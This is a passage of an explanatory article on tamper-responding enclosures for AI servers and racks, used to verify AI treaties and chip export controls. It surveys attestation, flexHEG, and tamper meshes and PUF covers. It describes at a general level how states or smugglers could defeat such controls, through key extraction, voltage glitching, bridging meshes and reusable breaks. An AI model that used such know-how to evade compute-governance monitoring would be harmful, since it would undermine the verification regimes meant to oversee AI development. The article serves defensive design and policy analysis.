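# Protecting AI Chips with Tamper-Responding Enclosures around Servers and Racks

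## What does it mean to protect the server or rack instead of the chip?

A tamper-responding enclosure is a case for electronic hardware. Its sensors detect attempts to open or pierce it and trigger an automatic response, such as erasing the secret keys inside. Small enclosures have protected cryptographic processors for decades. Since 2024, researchers in AI governance have proposed larger ones for the computers that train and run AI models. These are meant to let a country show others that it is keeping an agreement about AI, even though it owns the hardware and could otherwise alter it.

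Suppose a state has signed a treaty that caps the computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Its data centres hold many thousands of AI processors, and monitoring equipment beside them counts the computation and reports the totals abroad. The state owns the buildings and employs the guards and engineers. Foreign inspectors visit a few times a year. Between visits, the state's specialists have physical access to every machine and can use any tool on it, for as many years as the hardware lasts. The treaty is worth little if they can make the equipment report false totals without anyone abroad finding out.

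The state that must show its compliance is the prover, and the party that checks its claims is the verifier. Under some agreements every member is both, as Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Satellites can find large data centres and spies may learn a good deal more, but Harack and colleagues doubt that such methods give a verifier reliable, continuing access to the details of everything a rival computes. On-site inspection has the strongest precedent in existing treaties. However, it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Between visits, the verifier therefore has to rely on what the hardware in the prover's building reports about itself.

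### From the accelerator to the data centre

An accelerator is a processor specialised for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), together with its attached memory. Training a large model takes thousands of them. Meta used 16,000 NVIDIA H100 accelerators to train the largest version of Llama 3, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025).

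Data centres install accelerators in servers, which sit in racks. In NVIDIA's NVL72 design, the smallest removable computing unit is the server, also called a tray or node. Each server holds four of NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation GPUs, two general-purpose processors and the network cards that connect it to other machines. The rack is a cabinet holding 18 of these servers and separate trays of switches. The switches connect all 72 GPUs through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast short-range connection, so that they can work as one machine. Optical cables run from the network cards to other racks. A second network leads to storage and the internet, and a third carries management signals.

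The terms for groupings larger than a rack are less standardised. Harack and colleagues use "pod" for a group of dozens to hundreds of accelerators that operators intend to use together for training or inference (running a finished model). One NVL72 rack is a pod, and several linked racks can form a larger one. The data centre houses all of the racks and pods. An operator would need 4,000 NVL72 servers, or about 220 racks, to match the number of accelerators Meta used.

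A secure enclosure is a physical barrier with sensors or seals, and it can go around any of these units. Its surface is the security boundary. The enclosure protects the hardware and signals inside, but the prover can tap or alter any wire outside, so data that crosses the boundary needs encryption or monitoring. If each accelerator has its own enclosure, all the NVLink traffic among the 72 GPUs has to cross a boundary, whereas an enclosure around the whole rack keeps that traffic inside. The rack enclosure needs openings for the optical cables, the storage and management links, the power supply and the cooling liquid.

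### What the enclosure guards

Much of the verifier's trust depends on keys, which are secret numbers stored in the devices. Each device uses its root-of-trust key to sign attestations, which are statements about the device's identity and the software it runs. A verifier can check the signature remotely, but a valid signature proves only that the signer had the key. If the prover's engineers extract the key, they can sign any statement on an ordinary computer, and the verifier won't detect the forgery. Harack and colleagues expect remote attestation to give robust results provided that nobody has compromised the root of trust.

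The monitoring hardware needs protection too. The best-known proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), puts a secure enclosure around both the accelerator and a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor is a small auditable chip that monitors the accelerator and checks that agreed rules are followed. One physical attack that Petrie and Aarne consider is an edit to the circuitry that resets the count of operations. Another is a brief voltage glitch, timed to when a device checks the signature on its built-in software at start-up. If the device has no defences against this, the check wrongly passes and unauthorised code loads.

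Even an intact guarantee processor will give wrong answers if it receives wrong readings. These readings may come from the accelerator's memory, network traffic or power consumption, and someone who can reach the wires that carry them can substitute false data. Petrie and Aarne therefore judge how trustworthy a measurement is partly by whether it is taken inside the enclosure.

A treaty depends on all this because a state usually has to prove that it has *not* trained a forbidden model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this in which the devices issue signed receipts for every piece of work. The state then shows that none of that work contributed to a training run above the limit, and that the receipts add up to the full capacity of its data centres. It doesn't have to reveal details of its models, which it would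 be reluctant to do.

The scheme needs honest receipts from nearly every machine. If 2,048 of the 16,000 accelerators in a data centre issued receipts for routine work they never did, the records would still add up, but about an eighth of the site would be free for other work. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the same number of accelerators to train its V3 model in 56 days.

### Resistance, evidence and response

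Tamper resistance makes physical modification slower, harder or more expensive. Tamper evidence leaves a sign for an inspector to find later, as a good seal does. Tamper response is an automatic action when tampering is detected, such as erasing keys or disabling the hardware. One enclosure can combine them. Several flexHEG papers also use the term "tamper-proof" for enclosures, which is best read as an aspiration. Harack and colleagues reserve that term for theoretical hardware that nobody could modify without destroying it, and they warn that even resistance and evidence are very hard to achieve against a state willing to spend time and money.

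How much of this protection a treaty needs depends on the kind of cheating it has to withstand. A covert adversary cheats only if the risk of discovery is low, while an overt adversary no longer cares about discovery, perhaps because it is leaving the treaty. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence can deter covert cheating, since opening many enclosures would leave traces for inspectors. Tamper evidence does not stop a government that has decided to expel inspectors, so the enclosure then has to disable the accelerators before anyone can bypass the rules built into them.

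Treaties differ in the same way. If the hardware only has to show what a state has done so far, the treaty's designers need to worry about covert cheating, because a state that is openly in breach no longer needs false reports. If the hardware must also keep blocking forbidden training after the agreement collapses, they must plan for both covert and open adversaries.

### The smuggler and the state

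Other needs will probably drive improvements in AI chip security before treaties do. Petrie and colleagues name two in their 2025 overview: protecting valuable models from theft and enforcing American export controls. The opponents in those cases are thieves and smugglers, and protection that is adequate against them may be far from adequate against a government.

A smuggler who moves accelerators across a border to a customer legally barred from having them needs the chips to work on arrival. If the chips carry a lock, such as one that stops them from running in the wrong country, the smuggler wants a cheap way around it. Once defeating the lock costs more than a working chip will sell for, smuggling is no longer profitable. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sets a similar target for flexHEG, which is to make circumvention cost so much per device that it is not worth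 it. This is more modest than the report's ideal of making circumvention technically impossible.

A state trying to defeat the enclosure holds the hardware lawfully and controls who enters the site. It has laboratories or can build them, can buy spare units to practise on, and has years to work. Petrie and Aarne think a covert state effort could employ hundreds of people with specialised expertise, and an overt one thousands of technical experts. By contrast, they think a company deceiving its own regulator would have to confine the secret to a few trusted employees for fear of whistleblowers. A state may also have helped design the enclosure, in which case they suggest it could steer the design towards one that is vulnerable to a particular laser attack.

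What an attacker stands to gain is also different. A government seeking a decisive lead in AI will not compare the cost of an attack with the resale price of a chip. The verifier should worry most about a reusable break, an attack that, once developed, works on further devices at little extra cost. For example, if a state spent a hypothetical $100 million finding such a break and used it on 16,000 accelerators, it would pay $6,250 for each, plus the labour of opening them.

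States do face some difficulties of their own. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing a model's data might take only one compromised device, but escaping a limit on use could mean modifying thousands or even millions. A covert attacker must also make every one of them look untouched at the next inspection, which a smuggler doesn't have to do. The verifier knows the site's address, and foreign intelligence services are looking for signs of the effort.

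The designers of many verification schemes would like to build on confidential computing, a defence already on some AI chips that shields a workload from the machine's operator and attests to the code that runs. But Harack and colleagues observe that NVIDIA did not intend confidential computing on its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

### From one accelerator to the pod

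FlexHEG grew out of a concept by David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple imagined devices that would automatically enforce rules agreed among many states. They would send nothing to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. In August 2024, a short call for research, *Memo* (2024), described a secure processor in a chassis that detects intrusion and permanently disables the chip, with its own power source. It presented the scheme as more targeted than export controls alone, and as a way to avoid chip registries and even human inspections.

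In the interim report of the same month, Petrie and colleagues gave each accelerator its own enclosure, which also held its memory and a secure processor. They preferred this layout partly because it was the simplest way to ensure that every accelerator carried the guarantees. One alternative they listed was a server-sized enclosure, with the checks running on network switches or on the processors that control a group of GPUs.

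Three reports followed in April 2025, on the overall concept, the engineering and the uses in international governance. The first, an overview by Petrie and colleagues, gave up much of the original vision as probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Nobody could justify near-perfect trust in a device before it had been widely used, so inspectors would have to visit occasionally, and they would need a register of owners and locations. A register makes larger enclosures easier to consider, because chips in a registered rack can share protection, while a chip at an unknown location needs its own. The overview therefore allows several chips in one enclosure under a single guarantee processor. The engineering report, by Petrie and Aarne, extends the range from a single chip to a server, a rack and "even larger configurations".

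Protecting the server or rack could also be faster, because an enclosure that fits around an existing one doesn't have to wait for a new chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to build flexHEG into all the leading accelerators. The older generation would then stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues wrote that most discussion of AI verification had focused on making chips hard to tamper with. They deliberately looked beyond the chip, to enclosures around pods, small data centres built into shipping containers, and full-size data centres. They favoured the pod for checking claims about training steps or exchanges with a finished model, because operators build pods for those jobs.

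By 2026 designers were working on boundaries around whole clusters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps record fingerprints of all the data that passes, so an auditor can later demand the original data and have it checked against the fingerprints. The scheme doesn't need any processor that both sides trust. But the taps would miss data sent over an undeclared wire, so a verifier would still want a barrier around the cluster or close inspection of it.

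The choice between protecting the chip and protecting the rack is therefore one of degree. FlexHEG began with an enclosure around each accelerator but also allows larger ones, and a designer can use both. To alter the logic on a chip, an attacker would probably need advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale. Petrie and Aarne think a second, larger enclosure would make it harder to get such tools into position. Harack and colleagues propose similar layers for network traffic, with monitored gateways at both the pod and the data centre. To send data out unseen, an attacker would then have to defeat at least two hardware roots of trust.

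## How far does protection on each chip go?

Current data-centre accelerators have built-in security features, and a verifier that could rely on them would have little reason to ask for an enclosure around the rack. NVIDIA designed the H100's security features mainly for cloud computing, where a customer rents a machine and does not want its owner to read the data or alter the program. These features can also help a government find out where an exported chip has gone. It is much less clear that they can withstand attacks by a state that owns the chips and has a laboratory.

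### From power-on to a signed report

Protection begins in the factory, where the manufacturer fuses the root-of-trust key into each chip. The manufacturer also issues certificates that let anyone who receives a signed message check that the signature traces back to a genuine chip.

When an operator switches the machine on, the chip first runs instructions from its own read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the usual sequence, called secure boot. The read-only code loads the firmware, the low-level software that prepares the chip for work, and checks the manufacturer's signature on it. The firmware runs and loads the next program only if the signature is valid. If an operator changes a single line of the firmware, for instance to make a counter of operations run slow, the signature no longer matches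 and the chip will not run it.

However, firmware remains validly signed even after someone finds a flaw in it, so an operator could reinstall an old version and exploit the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this. The chip stores the number of the oldest version it may accept, typically in microscopic fuses that it can blow but not restore, and rejects anything older.

During start-up the chip also takes a measurement of what it loads. It computes a hash of each program, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes, and combines it with the value already in a special register:

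new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

Software can extend this register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the final number depends on every program loaded and the order in which they loaded. To attest, the chip puts this number and its firmware version in a report, then signs the report with a key that the root-of-trust key certifies. The report must also include a random number supplied by the verifier, so the operator cannot reuse an old report. The verifier then compares the register's number with the one expected for the software it has approved.

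Confidential computing combines attestation with isolation. The customer's program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the owner's operating system cannot read. The customer releases data to it only after checking the attestation. On the H100, the GPU has its own attestation and encrypts the data it exchanges with the general-purpose processor beside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the feasibility study from April 2026, considers the H100's implementation the most relevant existing one for AI governance because the protected environment is on the accelerator itself. The early versions covered only one GPU at a time, and NVIDIA indicated that a later generation would cover several.

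These protections would leave gaps for a treaty verifier even if nobody touched the hardware. The measurement shows only what the machine loaded at launch, so the report still looks right if someone takes over the operating system an hour later. An attestation also covers only one protected environment, and the operator may be able to start a second one on the same machine to run something else. Gloria Z gives a rough calculation for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second. If the owner hides 1% of that capacity, the hidden part performs 10^24 operations in about 100 days, which is the strict limit in a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

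The H100 has counters for its operations, memory accesses and NVLink traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as the cheapest basis for metering but the weakest against an adversary, because they are meant for debugging and are accessible through the firmware.

### The attacks that makers exclude

NVIDIA did not intend Hopper's confidential computing to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, as Harack and colleagues observed. Such attacks are generally out of scope for confidential computing, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The same paper quotes a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

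The exclusion is sensible for a cloud company. The likely intruder is a dishonest employee or another customer, and the company can keep them away from the boards with locked cages and security cameras. In a treaty, the verifier is worried about the party that owns the cages and watches the cameras. Gloria Z thinks physically extracting keys would be "relatively low-hanging fruit" in that setting.

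In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, which showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat confidential computing on current Intel and AMD processors and undermine the NVIDIA GPU attestation that depends on it.

An attacker who extracts a key can forge reports, and so can anyone able to issue certificates for new keys, currently a few companies such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Gloria Z therefore describes the origin of the keys as the hardest part of the technology to accept, and says it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors based in one country. A physically unclonable function, which derives a key from random variations in the chip's own circuits, could remove the need for the manufacturer to install one. The rest of the chip would still be hard to audit. Open designs for roots of trust exist, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, but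 outsiders can see very little of how a factory turns a design into silicon.

### What export enforcement needs

American export officials want to know whether a chip sold to a company in Malaysia is still in Malaysia. That is far easier to establish than everything the chip has computed since it arrived.

One method is to time a message. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay gives a maximum distance:

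distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after one millisecond means the key that signed it is at most 150 kilometres away. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by adding delay, but cannot make it seem nearer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports Brass and Aarne's estimate that a few dozen landmarks would be enough and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

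In practice, cable detours and delays from network equipment limit the method's accuracy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait. The method also locates the key, not the accelerator. If a smuggler extracted the key and left it on a small computer in Malaysia, the replies would arrive on time while the accelerator ran elsewhere.

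Licensing goes further than checking a chip's location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that operate only while they have a valid cryptographic licence, so the issuer can stop a diverted chip by letting its licence lapse. In RAND's 2024 version, a GPU without a current licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance. No AI chip works this way yet, but RAND compared the idea to a product Intel already sold that let customers pay to unlock features of a processor they owned.

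Enforcement also depends on people reporting what they learn. The proposed Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to tell the government about possible diversion (Washington Examiner, *Pass the Chip Security Act*).

### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

Members of Congress introduced the Act in May 2025. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate bill, gives a deadline of 180 days for built-in location verification. The government would also have to finish a study of further measures, including tamper prevention and workload verification, within a year of the Act becoming law. If it found those measures appropriate, it could require them within another two years. This study is the part of the bill closest to what a treaty would need.

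The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser text on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The text gives the government a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, but the mechanism need not be on the chip itself. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify, and that the Commerce Department would choose among the options. Rehman objects that the audits need not be random or at short notice, so a customer could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came.

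In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, recalled the private reaction of NVIDIA's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this", in an interview summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

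As of 5 December 2026 the Act is not law, but it is close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last legislator whose approval the sponsors needed. Negotiators expected to release the final text within days. Also on 3 December, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers are taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

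NVIDIA has already begun to act on its own. On 30 November it said that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. It has not said when the requirement starts. The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. NVIDIA introduced it in 2025 and supplies it free. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software now monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is roughly the number that O'Gara and colleagues gave for a single frontier AI developer.

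NVIDIA will also keep sending people to customers' sites to check that products are still there. Software that the customer installs can stop reporting for innocent reasons or because the customer is hiding something, and a visit can show which. NVIDIA also has leverage over customers because they want more chips. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American firm with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence "by all means" if this helped its customers get approval.

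### A lock that is good enough against smugglers

None of these measures would stop a determined laboratory, but against smugglers they only have to make the trade unprofitable.

In an invented example, accelerators cost $30,000 each and sell for $40,000 on the black market. Removing the lock takes $3,000 of skilled labour per accelerator and ruins one in five. A smuggler who buys 100 accelerators pays $3 million for the hardware and $300,000 for the labour, then sells the surviving 80 for $3.2 million, losing $100,000. A lock that fails four times out of five can therefore still make smuggling unprofitable. The smuggler's customers will also want technical support and new firmware, and a firmware update could undo the bypass.

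Enforcement can also tolerate some failures. If a cloud company in Singapore loses 500 accelerators and location checks show that even 50 of them are missing, the authorities know which company to investigate, and NVIDIA can stop supplying it.

A government using the same clumsy method on the same accelerators could unlock 2,048 of them, the number on which DeepSeek trained V3, for about $23 million, or $11,250 for each one that survives. That would be a minor expense for a state that wanted a secret training run, even though it would be a poor investment for a smuggler. The state would probably also move on to a better method. It could spend several years and ruin a few hundred chips to find a reusable break.

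Some breaks are much easier to reuse than others. A key extracted from one chip works only for that chip's identity, so if the verifier has a register of all the keys, the attacker has to repeat the extraction for each machine it wants to free. A flaw in the read-only start-up code is far more useful to an attacker, since every chip of that model has it and the manufacturer cannot correct it with an update. An attack can also be cheap to carry out once the research is done. Plundervolt, an attack on Intel processors, needs no laboratory because it misuses an ordinary interface for adjusting the processor's voltage, causing errors that reveal keys. Gloria Z notes that makers could patch weaknesses of this kind. But they can patch only the weaknesses they know about, and a government that found one for its own use would not report it.

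### Three levels of attacker

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts attackers by their resources. Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules mostly attack through software, for instance by altering firmware where secure boot is weak. Existing techniques can in principle stop these attacks. Well-funded groups outside government can also attack physically, using equipment that anyone can buy to infer keys from a chip's power consumption or disturb its voltage at a critical moment. States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wires, edit its circuits or reconstruct the whole design.

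Smugglers fall somewhere between the companies and the well-funded groups. For both, the study's standard is that getting round the rules should cost more than obeying them. For states, it is only that an attack should leave evidence. This goal goes back to *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. RAND cautioned in the same year that keeping any mechanism secure in an adversary's possession needed more research.

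The study is more optimistic about protection against states than the example of the 2,048 accelerators would suggest. It argues that laboratory attacks do not scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a very capable state. This argument is strong for attacks that require delicate work on each chip, but weaker if a state uses its laboratory to find a flaw and then exploits it with simple tools. The later comparison of attack costs depends largely on which of these attacks a state can carry out.

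Evidence of tampering is also harder to get from a chip than from a sealed box. The study suggests, among other methods, cutting chips open to examine the cross-section. This destroys the chips, so inspectors could check only a sample. If a state had altered 2,048 of 16,000 accelerators, a random sample of 30 would include at least one altered chip about 98% of the time. If it had altered only 160, inspectors would have to destroy nearly 300 chips for a 95% chance of including one. They would also have to recognise the alteration, and a voltage glitch may leave no visible trace in the silicon.

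According to the study, the most worrying threat from states is compromise of the supply chain. An attacker who inserts a hidden weakness at the design firm, the factory or the packaging plant gets it into every chip of the production run without opening any of them. An enclosure around the finished rack would not help unless it was part of a scheme that doesn't rely on any chip being trustworthy.

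### The case for staying with the chip

The best argument for protecting the chip is that it is small. The circuits a designer has to defend on an H100 occupy about eight square centimetres of silicon, whereas a rack has doors, hoses and hundreds of cables, and its whole surface needs watching. To change a circuit on a modern chip, an attacker has to find and cut features far too small to see with a light microscope, without damaging those around them. Few laboratories have the machines to do this, and few people know how to use them.

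Designers could also make an attacker repeat the attack many times on the same chip. Petrie has proposed spreading 10,000 small security blocks across the accelerator, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Each block would check licences independently and have an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, that piece of circuitry would stop and the chip would produce faults. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that such small blocks have room for defences against glitches and leaked signals, which take up a good deal of space on payment cards. But even at twice the size, the blocks would take up only about 1% of the chip, so the objection seems to be more about design effort than area.

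Protection on the chip also starts early, because the key is already there when the chip leaves the factory. The verifier can check the key after shipping, storage and installation. An enclosure protects nothing until someone has assembled and closed the rack, and by then an attacker may have had weeks with the parts. On-chip protection also stays with a chip that goes missing on the way, which is why export enforcement has to work at the chip level.

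Protection on each chip would hardly change data-centre operators' daily work. Cooling liquid would flow as before, and a technician could pull out a failed server without breaking a seal or waiting for an inspector. If an attacker defeated the protection on one chip, the others would stay protected, whereas a hole in a rack enclosure could expose 72 accelerators at once.

The wires between the chips look like the weak point in this approach, since an attacker can reach them without opening any chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between components, which could also let a verifier confirm which accelerators are working together and limit how many may do so. In effect, this design would treat everything outside each chip as untrusted. An important question is how much encryption would slow links as fast as NVLink.

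Commercial demand also helps. Gloria Z points out that Apple, Google and WhatsApp are already building private AI services on trusted execution environments, so companies have a financial reason to fix the technology's faults. Sealed racks have no comparable market. If the Chip Security Act passes and its study of tamper prevention leads to a requirement, American law would also push chipmakers to improve protection on each chip.

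These are good reasons to want better chips, but nobody can add a shield or a new root of trust to an H100 that is already in a rack. New chips take years to spread, as Petrie and Aarne's estimate for flexHEG showed. CNAS's 2024 estimate was slightly longer: 18 months to four years for leading firms to develop secure governance mechanisms, and another four years to spread them widely enough. Even if the firms had started at once, the mechanisms would not be widespread enough until some time between 2029 and 2032.

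## How does an enclosure detect tampering?

An enclosure can be used with existing chips, but it has to detect intrusion reliably across a surface that may measure several square metres. Most experience with tamper-detecting enclosures comes from banking, where the protected device is often no bigger than a book.

Banks keep the keys to customers' PINs in hardware security modules (HSMs), small computers in strong metal cases. In early HSMs, power to the key memory ran through switches on the lid, so opening the lid erased the keys. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, describes what followed. Attackers cut through the casing, so manufacturers added light sensors and tilt switches, but a dishonest maintenance engineer could disable those on one visit and take the keys on the next. Manufacturers then set the core of the device in hard,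 opaque epoxy, but a patient attacker could scrape the epoxy away with a knife and lower a probe onto a chip.

That maintenance engineer is banking's closest equivalent to the prover in a treaty, because both have a good reason to be in the room, the right tools and time alone with the machine. To stop such people, the makers of the best HSMs cover the whole device with a sensor.

### A mesh of fine tracks

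The usual sensor is a mesh, a thin conducting track that winds back and forth until it covers the surface. A circuit inside the enclosure passes a small current through the track and measures its resistance:

resistance = resistivity of the material × length ÷ cross-section

A drill that cuts the track breaks the circuit, and the resistance becomes practically infinite. If the drill only nicks the track, the cross-section shrinks at that point and the resistance rises a little. A metal tool that touches two neighbouring runs of track lets current bypass the track between them, so the resistance falls.

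The width of the tracks determines the smallest drill that a mesh is certain to catch. If the tracks and the gaps between them are equally wide, a drill three times that width must sever at least one track. If a second layer of tracks covers the gaps in the first, twice the width is enough. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* that a standard for payment terminals in effect requires a mesh to catch a 0.3 mm drill. They found 1 mm tracks and gaps in an HSM from HP, whose mesh, by the same arithmetic, could miss a drill almost 3 mm wide.

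Attackers have tried to get past meshes by bridging them. In the mid-1980s IBM wound fine wire around a device and embedded it in epoxy. According to Anderson, an attacker could slowly sandblast the epoxy until the wires showed, then connect a bypass around the section to be cut. IBM later printed four overlapping zigzag patterns in a plastic sheet and surrounded the sheet with a chemically similar material, so that someone cutting in would struggle even to find the conductor. The envelope on the more recent IBM 4765 also has a different layout on each device, so a map of one envelope is of little use against another.

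A mesh monitored only for resistance is also vulnerable if the monitoring circuit loses power, because an attacker can then take as long as needed to measure a track and replace it with a resistor of the same value. The circuit therefore needs a battery and has to run from the day the factory arms it, including during shipping. Immler and colleagues report that manufacturers typically ship such modules in insulated boxes with gel packs, because cold or vibration can set off the alarm. An aircraft hold can reach −40 °C, and Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

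Some designs also measure capacitance. Two tracks separated by an insulator store a small amount of charge, which depends on how much they overlap, how far apart they are and what is nearby. Cutting or moving a track changes the capacitance, and a tool can change it by coming close without touching anything. The capacitance is so small that wires added by an attacker to bypass a track would disturb it.

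Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) explains that it is hard to make resistance or capacitance checks highly sensitive without also causing many errors. A newer method sends a sharp electrical pulse into the mesh and times the echoes. Part of the pulse reflects wherever the track's electrical properties change, so an intact mesh has a characteristic pattern of echoes, and damage adds a new one. *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2026) describes a pulse circuit that costs less than €10 in parts and can separate events 200 trillionths of a second apart. This corresponds to about 1.5 cm of track, because the signal travels out and back at roughly half the speed of light. In tests, the circuit detected several advanced attacks, including contact with an oscilloscope probe and fine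 soldering, without missing any.

Their method also works with ordinary printed circuit boards. Commercial envelopes are made with specialised processes, and Immler and colleagues warn that buyers may depend on a single supplier. That would be as much of a problem for a treaty as relying on one country's chipmakers. *Time-Domain Reflectometry for Tamper Indication in Unattended Monitoring Systems for Safeguards* (Tedeschi, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes the first year of a study at an American national laboratory of whether pulse echoes could also reveal tampering with monitoring equipment that nuclear inspectors leave behind.

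Active sensing of this kind can respond in about a millisecond, according to Petrie and Aarne, but it is difficult to apply to a surface as large as a cabinet's. A cabinet 60 cm wide, 120 cm deep and 220 cm tall has a surface of more than nine square metres. Covering it with two layers of tracks 0.1 mm wide and 0.1 mm apart would take more than 90 km of track, and a break anywhere would look like an attack. A designer would have to divide the surface into panels, each with its own monitoring circuit, and then protect the seams between panels and every opening for a cable or hose.

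### A cover that produces its own key

To avoid needing a battery, Immler and colleagues built a cover that acts as a physically unclonable function (PUF), so the key comes from random variations in the cover. While the power is off, no key exists in the device and there is nothing to erase.

The cover is a flexible circuit board 140 mm square and about a quarter of a millimetre thick. It has two layers of 16 electrodes each, and the electrodes of one layer cross those of the other. The circuit can measure the capacitance between the two electrodes at each of the 256 crossings, called nodes. Each node consists of about 1,800 tiny overlaps between tracks. Manufacturing leaves the tracks slightly uneven, so no two covers have the same set of capacitances. The differences are around 30 femtofarads (quadrillionths of a farad), less than a thousandth of a node's total capacitance. To isolate these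 differences, the circuit compares neighbouring nodes, which cancels most of what they have in common, and obtains 128 values.

At the factory, the device converts these values into a key, uses the key to encrypt its secrets, and discards the key. At every later start-up, it measures the cover again and rebuilds the key. Measurements are never perfectly repeatable, so the device sorts each value into one of 40 broad ranges and uses an error-correcting code to repair the few that land in the wrong range. If someone has damaged the cover, too many values are wrong for the code to repair, so the device cannot rebuild the key and the secrets stay encrypted.

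Once the device is running, however, the key and the decrypted secrets are in its working memory, and a PUF that works only at start-up would not protect them. So the same electrodes keep monitoring the cover while the power is on. One pass over the whole cover takes about 38 milliseconds, or 384 milliseconds with the extra measurements used at start-up to reduce noise. Both times are shorter than the seconds that Petrie and Aarne allow for generating a key from a PUF, but longer than the millisecond they allow for active sensing.

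The team measured 115 covers and attacked several of them with a small rotary drill. A single 0.3 mm hole always cut at least one electrode in each layer. They estimated that such a hole would shift at least 23 of the 128 values, destroying about 80 bits of the key and leaving an attacker around 10^24 combinations to try. In one drilled cover, 47 values shifted.

Repairs helped the attacker considerably. The researchers drilled a 5 mm hole, wide enough for a probe that picks up signals from a chip, and reconnected the severed electrodes with very thin copper wire. They made the attack easier by removing the chip's packaging in advance, leaving out the heatsink and repairing the inner layer before they mounted the cover. Eighteen values were still wrong, a loss of 62 bits, which they no longer considered computationally infeasible to recover. After they repaired a 0.3 mm hole, only eight values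 were wrong. At their figure of about 3.5 bits per value, an attacker could find the missing part of the key in roughly 200 million guesses, which an ordinary computer could make quickly. The attacker would also have to read out the remaining values, and the researchers did not see how anyone could do that through such a small hole.

In both cases, a separate check of the total capacitance would still have raised the alarm. The cover therefore depends on several measurements that are hard to defeat at the same time. The team lacked the tools to try one attack, cutting a piece out of one cover to patch another, but a state could certainly obtain those tools.

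Other tests went well. X-rays showed the mesh clearly through its copper shield but revealed nothing useful about the capacitances. The key remained recoverable between −20 °C and +60 °C, a far wider range than the 10 °C to 35 °C IBM specifies for operating its 4765, although the researchers tested only three covers this way. They were aiming for security comparable to the third of the four levels in the American standard for such devices, and they tested the top cover alone, without the resin and secured seams of a finished product.

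An operator would need about 480 covers of this size to wrap a rack. The electronics could combine the covers' values into one key, but the key would be lost if any cover aged badly or a technician dented one. The unit was also never meant to be opened for repairs, even by its owner.

### Radio waves inside the case

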